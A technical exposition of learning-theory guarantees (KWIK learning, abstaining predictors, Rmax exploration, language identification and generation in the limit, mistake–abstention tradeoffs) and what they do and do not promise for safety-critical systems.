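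A prediction based on a class is therefore unreliable until the learner knows that the class contains the true rule. This is why the union algorithm abstains whenever one of its members does, even if all the others make predictions. It is also why a KWIK bound must hold even for rules outside H. In a union, most members usually work with classes that don't contain the true rule, and if one of them could abstain forever, so could the union algorithm.

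With noisy labels, a single observation can't rule out a learner. If one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30% and another at 60%, a wet day is compatible with both. The *noisy union* algorithm therefore compares learners' errors over many observations. In the version for two learners, each works to a finer tolerance of ε/4. If their predictions differ by at most ε, the algorithm predicts the midpoint. This is off by at most 3ε/4, because one learner is within ε/4 of the truth and the midpoint is within ε/2 of that learner's prediction. If the predictions are further apart, the algorithm abstains, observes the outcome and adds each learner's squared error to that learner's total. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such disagreements, the learner with the lower total is the accurate one with probability at least 1 − δ/3. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, telling two forecasters apart may take 3,276 abstentions,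 in addition to those the forecasters need for their own learning. For k learners, the number of additional abstentions grows roughly as k log k.

### A Bayesian predictor that abstains

The noisy union chooses between learners only after it has seen a set number of disagreements. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2018), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, use a method that counts evidence against each candidate as soon as it arrives. Their learner observes a sequence of symbols and has to predict the next one. It has K candidate models, one of which generates the sequence, and in each model the next symbol may depend on all the previous ones.

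The learner's forecast is a weighted average of the candidate models' forecasts. The weights start equal, and after each symbol Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that assigned that symbol a higher probability. The average approaches the true model's forecast quickly, but the learner cannot tell how close it is, because measuring the gap would require knowing which model is true.

Lattimore and colleagues solve this by having the learner compute an upper bound on the gap. A candidate is plausible if the probability it gave to the sequence so far has never dropped below δ times the probability the average gave it. The bound is the greatest distance between the average forecast and any plausible candidate's forecast. The distance between two forecasts p and q is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible next symbols. The learner announces the average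 if the bound is at most ε and abstains otherwise. In effect, this is enumeration for probabilistic rules, with the plausible candidates as the version space and near-agreement in place of agreement.

An example with two candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 shows how this works. Under the first candidate, the symbols are tosses of a fair coin, and under the second, every symbol is a 1. Before any data, the average forecast gives a 75% chance of a 1, which is too far from the 100% forecast of "always 1", so the learner abstains. A 0 would refute "always 1" immediately, and the learner would announce 50% from then on. If only 1s arrive, both candidates stay plausible for five symbols. After the sixth, the fair coin's probability for the sequence is 3.1% of the average's, which is below δ. The learner, having abstained six times, drops the fair coin and announces a 99% chance of another 1. If the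 coin is in fact fair, that forecast makes the run a failure, but a fair coin starts with six 1s only once in 64 runs, which is within the 5% that δ allows.

The general proof has the same two parts. The first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model remains plausible throughout, even over an endless sequence, and that while it is plausible the real gap cannot exceed the ceiling. The second bounds the number of abstentions. A wrong model whose forecasts keep differing from the true model's soon becomes implausible, so the ceilings of all rounds add up to a finite total, which is of order K ln(K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Each abstention accounts for more than ε of that total, so the number of abstentions is at most of order (K/ε) ln(K/δ).

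An older KWIK algorithm for the same kind of problem, the *k-meteorologist* algorithm of 2009, has an equally good bound when error is measured the same way for both. It discards a model only after seeing a minimum number of observations on which the models differ. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their smoother elimination needs fewer abstentions in practice, but they did not test the two algorithms against each other. Both bounds grow slightly faster than the number of models. The Bayesian predictor reaches this worst case when only one model at a time differs from the average, similar to the example of the slowly rising dial, where rules are eliminated one at a time.

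This version of KWIK is easier for the learner than the original. The learner sees the next symbol whether or not it abstained, as a weather forecaster does, so it doesn't need to query a supervisor when it abstains. The true model generates the whole sequence, so no adversary chooses the inputs.

### Exploration, the original purpose

Li and colleagues designed KWIK for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in one of n states and picks one of m actions. That state-action pair determines the probability of each next state. The agent does not know these probabilities, so it has to balance using what it has learned against trying actions to learn more.

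Several algorithms from around 2000 had provable guarantees for this problem, and Li and colleagues noticed that each one separated the parts of the world it had learned accurately from those it had not. KWIK isolates that step. Learning the transition probabilities is an input-partition problem with one coin learner for each combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 such probabilities, and each needs 485 observations if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 for the whole collection. Each visit to a state-action pair provides an observation for all ten possible next states, so 485 visits to each of the 40 pairs, or 19,400 in all, are enough.

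The Rmax algorithm, published by Brafman and Tennenholtz in 2002, uses this information to choose the agent's actions. The agent treats a state-action pair as known once it has enough observations of it. For known pairs, it uses the estimated probabilities. For every unknown pair, it assumes that trying it leads to the highest possible reward from then on, just as the navigating agent assumed that untested edges were free. It then computes the best plan under these estimates and assumptions and follows it. If an unknown pair is within reach, the agent will tend to head for it. Either the pair is as good as the agent assumed, or the agent gains an observation that brings the pair closer to being known.

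This optimism limits the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one. If the agent will almost certainly stay among known pairs over the next stretch of its plan, its model is accurate wherever it goes. The plan must then be nearly optimal, because the agent preferred it to alternatives whose value it overestimated. If the agent has a fair chance of meeting an unknown pair, it will often gain a new observation, and it can need only a limited number of these before every pair is known. For Rmax, the resulting limit on steps with a poor policy is polynomial in the size of the problem.

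Real problems often have too many states to estimate each transition separately. A robot described by 20 on-off variables has about a million states, and with 4 actions it has more than four trillion transition probabilities. If each variable's next value depends only on the action and on three known variables, 32 coin learners per variable are enough, or 640 in total. If the designers do not know which variables matter, they can add a noisy union on top to find out. Li and colleagues describe the result as a four-level learner. The noisy union selects the pattern of dependence, a cross product separates the variables, an input partition separates the situations each variable can be in, and coin learners estimate the probabilities. They report that it is simpler and more efficient than the specialised algorithm Strehl and others published for the problem a year earlier.

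The bound on poor steps is much weaker than the guarantee safety researchers want. Like a mistake bound, it does not restrict when the poor steps happen or how much harm each one does. It also compares the agent's policy with the best policy *from the agent's current state*. If a robot drives into a canal and cannot get out, it has no good options left, so whatever it does next counts as optimal. The fatal turn counts as only one poor step, or a few, so the bound still holds.

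An Rmax agent treats an abstention as a reason to try the unknown action. Suppose an agent with the same optimism controls the dial, the machine produces more at higher settings, and the danger begins at 400. The highest setting that any of the 1,000 rules labels safe is 999, so the agent tries 999 first and wrecks the machine, which eliminates only one rule. If the engineers supply a new machine each time, the agent tries 998, then 997, and reaches 399 only after 600 wrecks. It then stays at 399, the highest safe setting. The learner inside the agent has abstained 601 times, within its limit of 999, and has never given a wrong answer.

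The KWIK learner worked correctly at every step, since each time it output ⊥ ("I don't know") for whether the setting was safe. But the agent could only get a label by trying the setting, and it responded to ⊥ by doing so. Li and colleagues mention that explicit predictions of certainty could help when mistakes have serious consequences, as in robust control. For that use, designers have to make the agent respond to ⊥ by avoiding the unknown setting instead, or by asking a supervisor before it acts.

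## What “zero”, “significant” and “after a learning period” mean

If the agent sends every ⊥ to a supervisor and waits for the answer, its KWIK guarantee comes close to the one Taylor and colleagues asked for: "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." But the guarantee is weaker than what most people would take those words to mean, because it has a small probability of failing, mistakes are measured by the size of a numerical error, and the end of the learning period has no fixed date.

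### Zero, except with probability δ

With δ = 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that a KWIK learner never gives a wrong answer, however long the run lasts.

A company that trains and deploys 1,000 such learners separately should still expect up to 10 to fail. If each fails independently with a probability of exactly 1%, the chance that all of them succeed is about 1 in 23,000. To bring the chance of any failure among the thousand down to 1%, the company can set δ to 1 in 100,000 for each learner. This takes fairly little extra data, since a coin learner with ε = 0.1 would need only 611 tosses instead of 265.

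If the company instead trains one learner and copies it 1,000 times, all the copies share the outcome of a single run, so they can't check one another's answers. The expected number of faulty copies is still at most 10, but there is up to a 1% chance that all 1,000 are faulty.

A failed run may also contain many wrong answers. A coin learner that sees 265 unrepresentative tosses will repeat the same bad estimate forever, because it receives no more labels once it starts answering.

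When labels have no noise, δ can be zero, as it is for the enumeration algorithm. But δ covers only bad luck within the model, not the chance that the model is wrong. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance that the true rule lies outside H, reducing δ from 1% to one in a million will not make them much more confident in the system.

### Which mistakes are significant

For numerical answers, Li and colleagues define a mistake as an error larger than ε. Suppose the learner predicts the pressure in the machine with the dial, and ε is 2 bar. The pressure rises by a quarter of a bar per setting and reaches 100 bar, where the machine bursts, at setting 400. The learner predicts 98.6 bar for setting 402, where the true pressure is 100.5 bar. An operator who compares this prediction with the limit of 100 bar runs the machine at that setting and wrecks it. The learner's run still counts as a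 success because the error was only 1.9 bar, which is within ε.

The operator can avoid this by running the machine only when the predicted pressure is below 98 bar, so that the true pressure must be below 100. But the learner may predict 98 bar or more for any setting from 384 upwards, so the operator may have to give up the 16 highest safe settings. A smaller ε would recover some of them but lead to more abstentions.

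A margin of this kind is much harder to accept when the learner is predicting the probability of a disaster. With ε = 0.01, a learner may answer "0%" when the true probability is 1%. To distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero, ε would have to be below one in a million, and at δ = 5% the coin learner's formula then requires more than 1.8 trillion observations. Other statistical methods need far fewer. About 3 million trials in a row without a disaster would support an upper limit of one in a million, but somebody would still have to run those trials.

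When the answer is a label or an action, there is no ε, so someone has to specify which errors count. A learner that calls setting 450 safe wrecks the machine, while one that calls setting 350 unsafe loses the factory some production. If only the first kind of error is significant, a learner that labels every setting unsafe makes zero significant mistakes from the first round without asking any questions. A guarantee about significant mistakes is therefore worth little unless the system is also guaranteed to be useful.

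The KWIK protocol also gives no priority to important questions. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that keeps asking its programmers about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the human-shaped things in its examples need brains, the programmers have long since lost interest. Both questions reflect real ambiguities in the training data. It is obvious to a human that the question about brains matters more, but a system that only checks whether its hypotheses disagree has no reason to ask it first.

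### When the learning period ends

"After a certain period" is the hardest of the three phrases to satisfy, because a KWIK bound limits how many times the learner abstains but not when.

Suppose the learner knows that 398 is safe and 400 is unsafe, so it is unsure only about 399. It can tell that it will abstain at most once more, but 399 may not come up for a million rounds, and a supervisor has to stay available the whole time. The learner can announce that it has finished only after it has seen the label for 399, which never happens if nobody chooses that setting.

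With i.i.d. inputs, abstentions must become rare. Let B be the KWIK bound of a learner that uses enumeration with noise-free labels, and let p_t be the probability that it abstains in round t.

1. The learner abstains exactly when the new input falls in the *region of disagreement*, which is the set of inputs on which at least two of the remaining hypotheses differ.
2. Deleting a hypothesis can remove inputs from this region but cannot add any, so the region never grows.
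3. Each input is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the probability of hitting the region never rises: p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ … ≥ p_T.
4. The sum of these T probabilities is the expected number of abstentions in the first T rounds, which is at most B.
5. Since p_T is the smallest of T numbers that add up to at most B, it is at most B/T.

For the dial, B is 999, so after a million rounds the probability of abstaining is below 0.1%.

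For threshold rules, the probability of abstaining in round T is much lower. The learner abstains only if the new setting is closer to the boundary than every earlier setting on the same side. At most two of the T settings can be the closest on their side, and all T are equally likely to have come last, so the probability is at most 2/T, or two in a million when T is one million.

Neither bound reaches zero, so whether the supervisor can leave depends on how long the system will stay in service. Over the next n rounds, the expected number of abstentions is at most nB/T. Keeping it below 0.01 for another million decisions takes about 100 billion rounds of learning under the general bound, or 200 million under the bound for thresholds. The inputs must also keep coming from the same distribution. This condition fails if operators who have always stayed below 300 start to need 450.

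### A last mistake without a date

Some older results in learning theory guarantee that a learner eventually stops making mistakes, but not by when. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from examples. A language here is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidates, one of which is the true language. An adversary shows it strings from the true language, eventually including every one, and after each string the learner names a candidate. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the learner is never told whether a guess was correct and never sees strings from outside the language.

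The Wikipedia article *Language identification in the limit* describes two stricter versions that Gold defined for contrast. In *finite identification*, the learner has to announce when it has the right answer. In *fixed-time identification*, it has to be right after a number of steps set in advance. "After a certain period" could mean either of these or identification in the limit, but a supervisor who wants to know when to leave needs one of the stricter versions.

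Kleinberg and Mullainathan show the difference with two candidates, "all strings" and "strings of even length". A learner can guess "even length" until it sees a string of odd length, and then switch permanently to "all strings". This strategy identifies either language in the limit. But if the true language is "all strings", the adversary can begin with a million strings of even length, and the learner will be wrong a million times before it switches. No deadline is possible, because any finite number of even-length strings fits both candidates.

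With infinitely many candidates, the learner may never stop making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this with arithmetic progressions. A simpler version of their argument takes as candidates the set of all integers and, for each s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set of integers from −s upwards. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, the adversary keeps going upwards forever, so that guess would have been correct and the learner is wrong forever. If the learner makes them all, the adversary shows every integer, so the true language is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

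In the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, Shafer (2021) presents the limitations of Gold's definition as a motivation for PAC learning. Unlike Gold's definition, PAC learning sets a deadline in advance through the sample size, though not for the last mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan made Gold's task easier. Their learner only has to output strings that belong to the language and that the adversary has not yet shown, without naming the language. They proved that some algorithm can do this in the limit for every countable list of infinite languages. In the example with two candidates, the learner can output new even-length strings from the first round and never be wrong, without finding out which language is the true one. However, the learner's outputs may come from an ever narrower part of the language.

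If the list is finite, all the learner's outputs are correct once it has seen a certain number of distinct strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) note in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that this number depends only on the list, not on the true language or the order of the strings. An adversary can still delay reaching it by repeating old strings, since repeats don't count.

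The deadline may also be very late even if the learner makes hardly any mistakes. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) considers two languages that share n strings. If n is a million, the adversary can show the shared strings first while the learner also outputs shared strings. When these run out, the learner has to output a string that is in only one of the languages, and the adversary declares the other language to be the true one. The learner makes a single mistake, in round 1,000,001.

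For a finite list of N languages, their algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes without delaying the deadline. It starts by giving every language a weight of 1. At each step, it outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. After seeing the adversary's string, it drops the languages that do not contain that string and doubles the weight of any remaining language that does not contain the string the algorithm output. Each mistake therefore doubles the true language's weight, while the total weight never rises above N. With 1,000 languages, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, the same limit as for the halving algorithm on the dial.

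When the list of languages is infinite, an algorithm can't guarantee both few mistakes and an early last mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose maximum number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the true language's position on the list, which nobody knows in advance. If the true language is 1,000th, the algorithm makes at most 30 mistakes. They also construct a list on which any algorithm that meets the deadlines from earlier work must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to the position.

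A guarantee in the limit may therefore imply nothing about any particular period. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, consider the languages that contain all but finitely many strings. There are countably many of these languages, so generation in the limit is possible. But for any number of rounds T, one of them excludes all of the learner's first T outputs, so all of those outputs are mistakes.

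Li, Raman and Tewari consider it too rigid to require that mistakes stop after a finite time in long interactions. They propose instead that the share of mistakes should tend to zero, at a rate that holds for every possible true language. This suits a system whose occasional errors are tolerable, but it would not satisfy Taylor and colleagues, because the total number of mistakes may still grow without limit. Another example from Li, Raman and Tewari is more encouraging for safety, because it shows that retiring a system on a fixed date can make a stronger guarantee possible. The strings come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each block contains at most one invalid string. A learner that knows it will run for T rounds can pick a large enough block and stay there, so it makes at most one mistake. A learner that has to run indefinitely must keep moving to new blocks and cannot guarantee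 that its mistakes will ever stop.

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, added a second unknown language made up of harmful strings. The adversary shows labelled examples from both languages, and a string may belong to both. The learner has to output new strings that are valid and not harmful. If only finitely many such strings exist, it must eventually output ⊥ instead. (Here ⊥ means "no safe output is left", not "I don't know", and the learner gets no label in return.)

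They prove that no algorithm can identify the safe language in the limit for every list of candidates, and that safe generation is at least as hard as Gold's problem. Suppose a safe generator worked for every list. We could give it candidate A as the valid language and candidate B as the harmful one. If A lies inside B, nothing is safe to output, so the generator must eventually settle on ⊥. We could therefore use its outputs to work out which candidates lie inside which others. A learner could then put smaller languages before larger ones that contain them and always guess the first language that fits the examples. This would identify the true language in the limit for every list, which Gold showed is impossible.

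These are worst-case results, and some versions of the problem are solvable. If only finitely many valid strings are harmful, the adversary will eventually have shown all of them, and a learner that never repeats an old string cannot output them after that. Safe generation is also possible if every candidate for the valid language contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for the harmful one. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that narrow definitions of harm are achievable, while very broad ones can make the task intractable. Even in the solvable cases, the learner may output any finite number of harmful strings before some unknown point. This guarantee is much weaker than a KWIK guarantee, which also forbids wrong answers during the learning period.

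### Letting the learner choose the questions

Learning can have a definite end if the learner chooses which inputs to ask about. On the dial, it can ask about 500 and then keep asking about the middle of the remaining range. After at most 10 answers, only one rule is left, and the learner can then label any setting without mistakes or abstentions, even if an adversary picks the settings. This is *exact learning by queries*, a model that Dana Angluin developed in the 1980s.

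For any finite class H with noise-free labels, a learner that chooses its own questions needs at most |H| − 1 of them, because it can keep asking about inputs on which its remaining hypotheses disagree. Some classes need that many in the worst case. For example, if exactly one of the 1,000 settings is unsafe, the learner may have to ask about 999 of them. Enumeration has the same bound in the KWIK model, but its 999 abstentions may be spread over decades because it doesn't choose its inputs, while a learner that does can ask all its questions on the first day.

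This only works if someone can answer the questions safely. If the danger begins at 400, running the machine at 500 to get a label would wreck it, so the supervisor would have to know the answer from the machine's design or test a spare. The learner must also be able to get the inputs it wants to ask about. It can easily name a dial setting, but to ask about a Soviet tank under cloud, it would need someone to find or stage a photograph.

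Angluin also studied questions in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the supervisor either confirms it or gives a counterexample. The halving algorithm would need at most 10 such proposals for the dial, and the supervisor's confirmation would show that learning was over. But a supervisor who can check a rule against every possible input may not need a learner to find the rule.

The table below assumes realizability. B is the KWIK bound, and N is the number of languages on a finite list.

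| Model | Mistakes | Abstentions or queries | End of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC learning, i.i.d. inputs | Rate at most ε, with probability 1 − δ; total unbounded | None | Fixed sample size |
| Mistake bound, adversarial inputs | Total bounded | None | No date |
| KWIK, adversarial inputs | None, with probability 1 − δ | At most B | No date |
| Enumeration with noise-free labels, i.i.d. inputs | None | At most B; probability at most B/T in round T | No date, but abstentions become rare |
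| Identification in the limit, where possible | Finite in each run, with no general bound | None | Exists, but no date |
| Generation in the limit, infinite list | Finite in each run, with no general bound | None | Exists, but no date |
| Generation, finite list | At most log₂ N | None | Fixed number of distinct strings |
| Safe generation in the limit, where possible | Finite in each run, with no general bound | ⊥ only if safe strings run out | Exists, but no date |
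| Exact learning by queries, finite class, noise-free labels | None | At most \|H\| − 1 queries | After the last query |

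## How many queries it takes to avoid every mistake

A KWIK learner with a bound of B may need a supervisor to answer B queries when it abstains, and B can be far larger than the number of mistakes another learner would make by always guessing. A KWIK learner that guesses instead of abstaining makes at most B mistakes, but there is no general way to convert a learner with a low mistake bound into a KWIK learner with the same bound, because it may be unable to identify which of its predictions are doubtful.

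### One mistake or a million questions

Suppose a control panel has 20 switches, and exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways of setting them causes an explosion. The learner has to say whether each combination is safe. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses a hypothesis class of this kind to show how much the two models can differ. A learner that always answers "safe" makes at most one mistake, since its first wrong answer reveals the dangerous combination. A KWIK learner can't answer "safe" for any new combination, because the hypothesis that it is the dangerous one is still in the learner's version space. If the dangerous combination comes up last, the learner abstains 1,048,575 times.

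A cautious learner has to ask even when a guess would very probably be right. For example, if every combination is equally likely to be the dangerous one, "safe" is the right answer to the first input with a probability of 99.9999%. Tolerating a failure probability δ reduces the number of queries only slightly. With δ = 5%, the learner may call a random 5% of the combinations safe without asking, which still leaves about 996,000 to ask about.

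Balsubramani calls the demand for absolute certainty "excessively strong" in this example. Whether it is depends on how much harm a mistake does. On this panel, the bold learner's one mistake causes the explosion, so its low mistake bound does not keep people nearby safe.

The gap also appears in more ordinary classes. A *conjunction* is a rule that holds when all the variables on some list are on. For example, a machine might start only if certain of the 20 switches are on, and the others don't matter. A learner that is allowed mistakes can start with the strictest rule, that all 20 must be on, and predict "won't start" whenever its rule fails. If the machine starts anyway, every switch that was off must be irrelevant, so the learner drops those switches from its rule. Each mistake removes at least one switch, so there are at most 20 mistakes. If the machine may also require some switches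 to be off, the learner starts with 40 possible requirements. The first mistake removes 20 of them and each later one removes at least one more, so there are at most 21 mistakes, or n + 1 with n switches.

Suppose the 20 switches are arranged in ten pairs and the machine needs one particular switch from each pair to be on. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules. An input with exactly one switch on in each pair starts the machine under only one of them, so these inputs behave like the combinations on the exploding panel. The environment can force a KWIK learner to abstain at least 1,023 times, or 2^(n/2) − 1 times for n switches. If the machine may need any ten of the 20 switches, the number of inputs that start it under only one rule rises to 184,756. If the rule may also require switches to be off, each combination has a rule that only it satisfies, and the number is over a million again.

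### Fewer questions for a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a middle ground by letting the learner make up to k mistakes. Like the halving algorithm, their learner takes a vote among its remaining hypotheses, but it also considers the size of the minority.

With 1,000 rules and one permitted mistake, the cut-off is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6. If 31 rules or fewer are in the minority, the learner predicts with the majority. Otherwise it abstains. Until it makes a mistake, each abstention deletes at least 32 rules, so it can abstain at most 31 times. If it makes a mistake, the minority was right, which leaves at most 31 rules. The learner can't make another mistake, so it switches to enumeration, which abstains at most 30 more times. The total is at most 61 abstentions, compared with 999 for enumeration alone.

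With two permitted mistakes, the first cut-off is 100. The learner abstains at most ten times before its first mistake, which leaves fewer than 100 rules, and then runs the one-mistake version, which needs at most 2√100 = 20 abstentions. In general the cut-off starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)), the learner recalculates it after every mistake, and it abstains at most

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

times. All of this assumes that the learner sees the true label in every round. In KWIK proper it sees nothing after an answer, so it would not find out that it had used its permitted mistake.

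The method resembles a well-known puzzle in which somebody with two identical eggs must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible. With one egg, the only reliable method is to go up one floor at a time. With two, they can go up in large steps until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors between the last safe drop and the break one by one. For 1,000 floors, the best plan is to start at floor 45 and make each step one floor shorter than the last, which takes at most 45 drops. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg because it confines the search to a small range, and a learner allowed k mistakes is like somebody with k + 1 eggs.

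Shortening the steps improves the learner too. Sayedi and colleagues mention that a cut-off which changes after every example lowers the bound for k = 1 from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|). Balsubramani suspected that more could be gained for larger k, and Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the sharper bound. Their formula counts mistakes and abstentions together. The total is at most the largest t for which

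1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. For 1,000 hypotheses, the two bounds are:

| Mistakes allowed (k) | Abstentions, by the 2010 formula | Mistakes and abstentions together, by the 2016 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 19 | 10 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

In the last row the learner needs no abstentions at all, because the halving algorithm makes at most nine mistakes without any.

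Allowing one mistake instead of none saves far more questions than allowing any further mistake. But suppose a careful operator turns the dial up one notch at a time and the danger begins at 400. Enumeration asks 400 questions and the machine survives. The one-mistake learner asks none, because at each setting only one remaining rule, the one that puts the start of the danger exactly there, classifies the setting as unsafe, and the learner goes against it. At 400 that rule is right and the machine is wrecked. The learner has stayed within its limit of one mistake, but asking at 400 would have prevented the wreck.

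Counting votes is also slow when the class is large. There are already a million ways to choose which of 20 switches set off an alarm, if any one of the chosen switches is enough. For such rules, called *monotone disjunctions*, Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that sorts the switches into triggers, harmless switches and undecided ones:

- If a known trigger is on, the learner answers "alarm". If only harmless switches are on, it answers "no alarm".
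- If no known trigger is on and exactly one undecided switch is, the learner abstains, and the label settles that switch.
- If no known trigger is on and two or more undecided switches are, the learner answers "alarm". If that is wrong, all of those switches are harmless.

The learner settles one switch with each abstention and at least two with each mistake. With 20 switches, it makes at most ten mistakes, and a run with M mistakes has at most 20 − 2M abstentions. The usual learner, which never abstains, may make 20 mistakes, so this one is better whenever an abstention does less harm than a mistake. A refined version also stores pairs of switches that contain at least one trigger. It makes at most six mistakes but may abstain up to 30 times. Zhang and Chaudhuri say that Demaine and Zadimoghaddam extended this work in 2013 with further efficient algorithms for disjunctions.

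There are infinitely many linear rules, so Sayedi and colleagues replace the vote count with an estimate of volume. The learner compares how much of the space of possible weights would give each answer to the question.

### A dimension for abstaining learners

The size of H is a crude measure of difficulty. Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether some dimension could characterize KWIK learning as the VC dimension characterizes PAC learning. For yes-or-no labels without noise, Zhang and Chaudhuri's *extended Littlestone dimension* does this for every number k of allowed mistakes, including zero.

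The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the depth of a tree that an adversary follows while always declaring the learner wrong. If the learner may abstain, the adversary must also choose in advance which label to reveal after an abstention. Each node of the extended tree has an input, a solid branch for each label, and a dashed branch alongside the solid one for the label chosen. The adversary takes the solid branch for the opposite label when the learner predicts, and the dashed branch when it abstains. A learner allowed k mistakes can go down at most k solid branches. The dimension for k is the largest m for which some tree forces every such learner through at least m rounds, each of them a mistake or an abstention.

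When k = 0, only dashed branches matter. The dimension is then the length of the longest sequence of labelled inputs where the surviving hypotheses disagree on each input. This is exactly the number of abstentions a KWIK learner may need for that class. When k equals the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the two dimensions are the same and the learner doesn't need to abstain.

The dimension also gives an optimal deterministic algorithm. When the hypotheses disagree, the learner calculates the maximum number of further rounds that could follow each of its three possible moves, and picks the move with the lowest maximum. Suppose it has all 1,000 dial rules and one permitted mistake, and the next setting puts 45 rules in the minority. A wrong prediction could lead to 44 abstentions, whereas abstaining leads to at most 43 further rounds, so it abstains. If the minority has 43 rules, a wrong prediction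 could lead to only 42 abstentions, while the figure for abstaining is still 43, so it predicts. The minority size at which the learner starts to abstain falls as the version space shrinks, just as the steps get smaller in the egg puzzle.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that threshold rules like those for the dial reach the 2016 formula exactly. No class of 1,000 hypotheses is harder, so a designer who knows only the size of H has to plan for the numbers in the right-hand column. Computing the dimension of the actual class may let the designer plan for smaller numbers.

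When the class is infinite, allowing one fewer mistake can raise the number of abstentions needed from zero to infinity. Suppose there are infinitely many possible inputs and at most three are dangerous. A learner that may make three mistakes can answer "safe" for every input it hasn't already seen to be dangerous, and never needs to abstain. A learner that may make only two needs an unlimited number of abstentions. Whenever it answers "safe" for a new input, the adversary can declare that input dangerous, and whenever it abstains, the adversary can declare the input safe. After two mistakes it has to abstain on every new input forever.

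### Charging only for unnecessary abstentions

These bounds assume that an adversary may choose every input. For a continuous dial, this assumption makes the extended dimension infinite for every k, even though a few hundred random examples are enough for PAC learning. In 2023, Surbhi Goel and co-authors proposed a model between fully adversarial and fully random inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) describes and extends it. In this model, some inputs are *clean*, meaning drawn independently from one fixed distribution. An adversary may insert any number of others, and the learner never finds out which are which. The labels are always correct, and some rule in H fits them all. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

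Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that can guess which way a program will branch and start work early. A wrong guess wastes effort. If the processor waits instead, it is no slower than one that never guesses, so its designers mind waiting only on ordinary programs, where they expected a speed-up.

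This way of counting is lenient for a system that relies on a supervisor. If an adversary inserts half a million inputs among a million, the learner may send all of them to its supervisor without any counting as errors. The results limit how often the learner queries the supervisor about ordinary inputs, but unlike a KWIK bound, they don't cap the supervisor's total workload.

If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, the price is low. Blanchard and colleagues measure its remaining uncertainty with a single number. Let V be the version space and d the VC dimension of H, and let ρ_k be the probability that V can label k random clean inputs in every possible way. The measure is

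Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β is a number the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner computes what Θ would become under each of the two labels. If both values are above three-quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

On a continuous dial with uniformly distributed clean settings, d is 1 and ρ₁ is the width of the interval in which the danger might begin, as a share of the dial. With β set to a million, Θ is one plus a million times that width. As long as the interval is wider than a millionth of the dial, a new setting inside it creates two parts, at least one of which has a Θ no more than three-quarters of the current value, so the learner guesses that the danger begins in the wider part. It starts to abstain only when the interval is narrower than a millionth of the dial, and a clean setting then falls inside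 it less than once in a million draws on average.

Every mistake reduces Θ by at least a quarter. It starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, so over T rounds the learner guarantees

mistakes ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3), and expected wrongful abstentions ≤ 2T/β.

For d = 10, T = 10^6 and β = 10^6, this gives at most 10 × 13.82 / 0.288, or about 480, mistakes and at most 2 wrongful abstentions on average. The mistake bound holds in every run, even against an adversary who reacts to the learner. The bound for the algorithm of Goel and co-authors was on the order of d² ln T mistakes, so the new bound is smaller by a factor of d.

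Four hundred and eighty mistakes in a million rounds is a very low rate, but it is far from zero, and changing β doesn't eliminate the remaining mistakes. At β = 100 the limit falls to 160 mistakes, with up to 20,000 wrongful abstentions. At β = 2 the limit is 38 mistakes, but the second bound then allows the learner to abstain on every clean input, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee of fewer mistakes than that.

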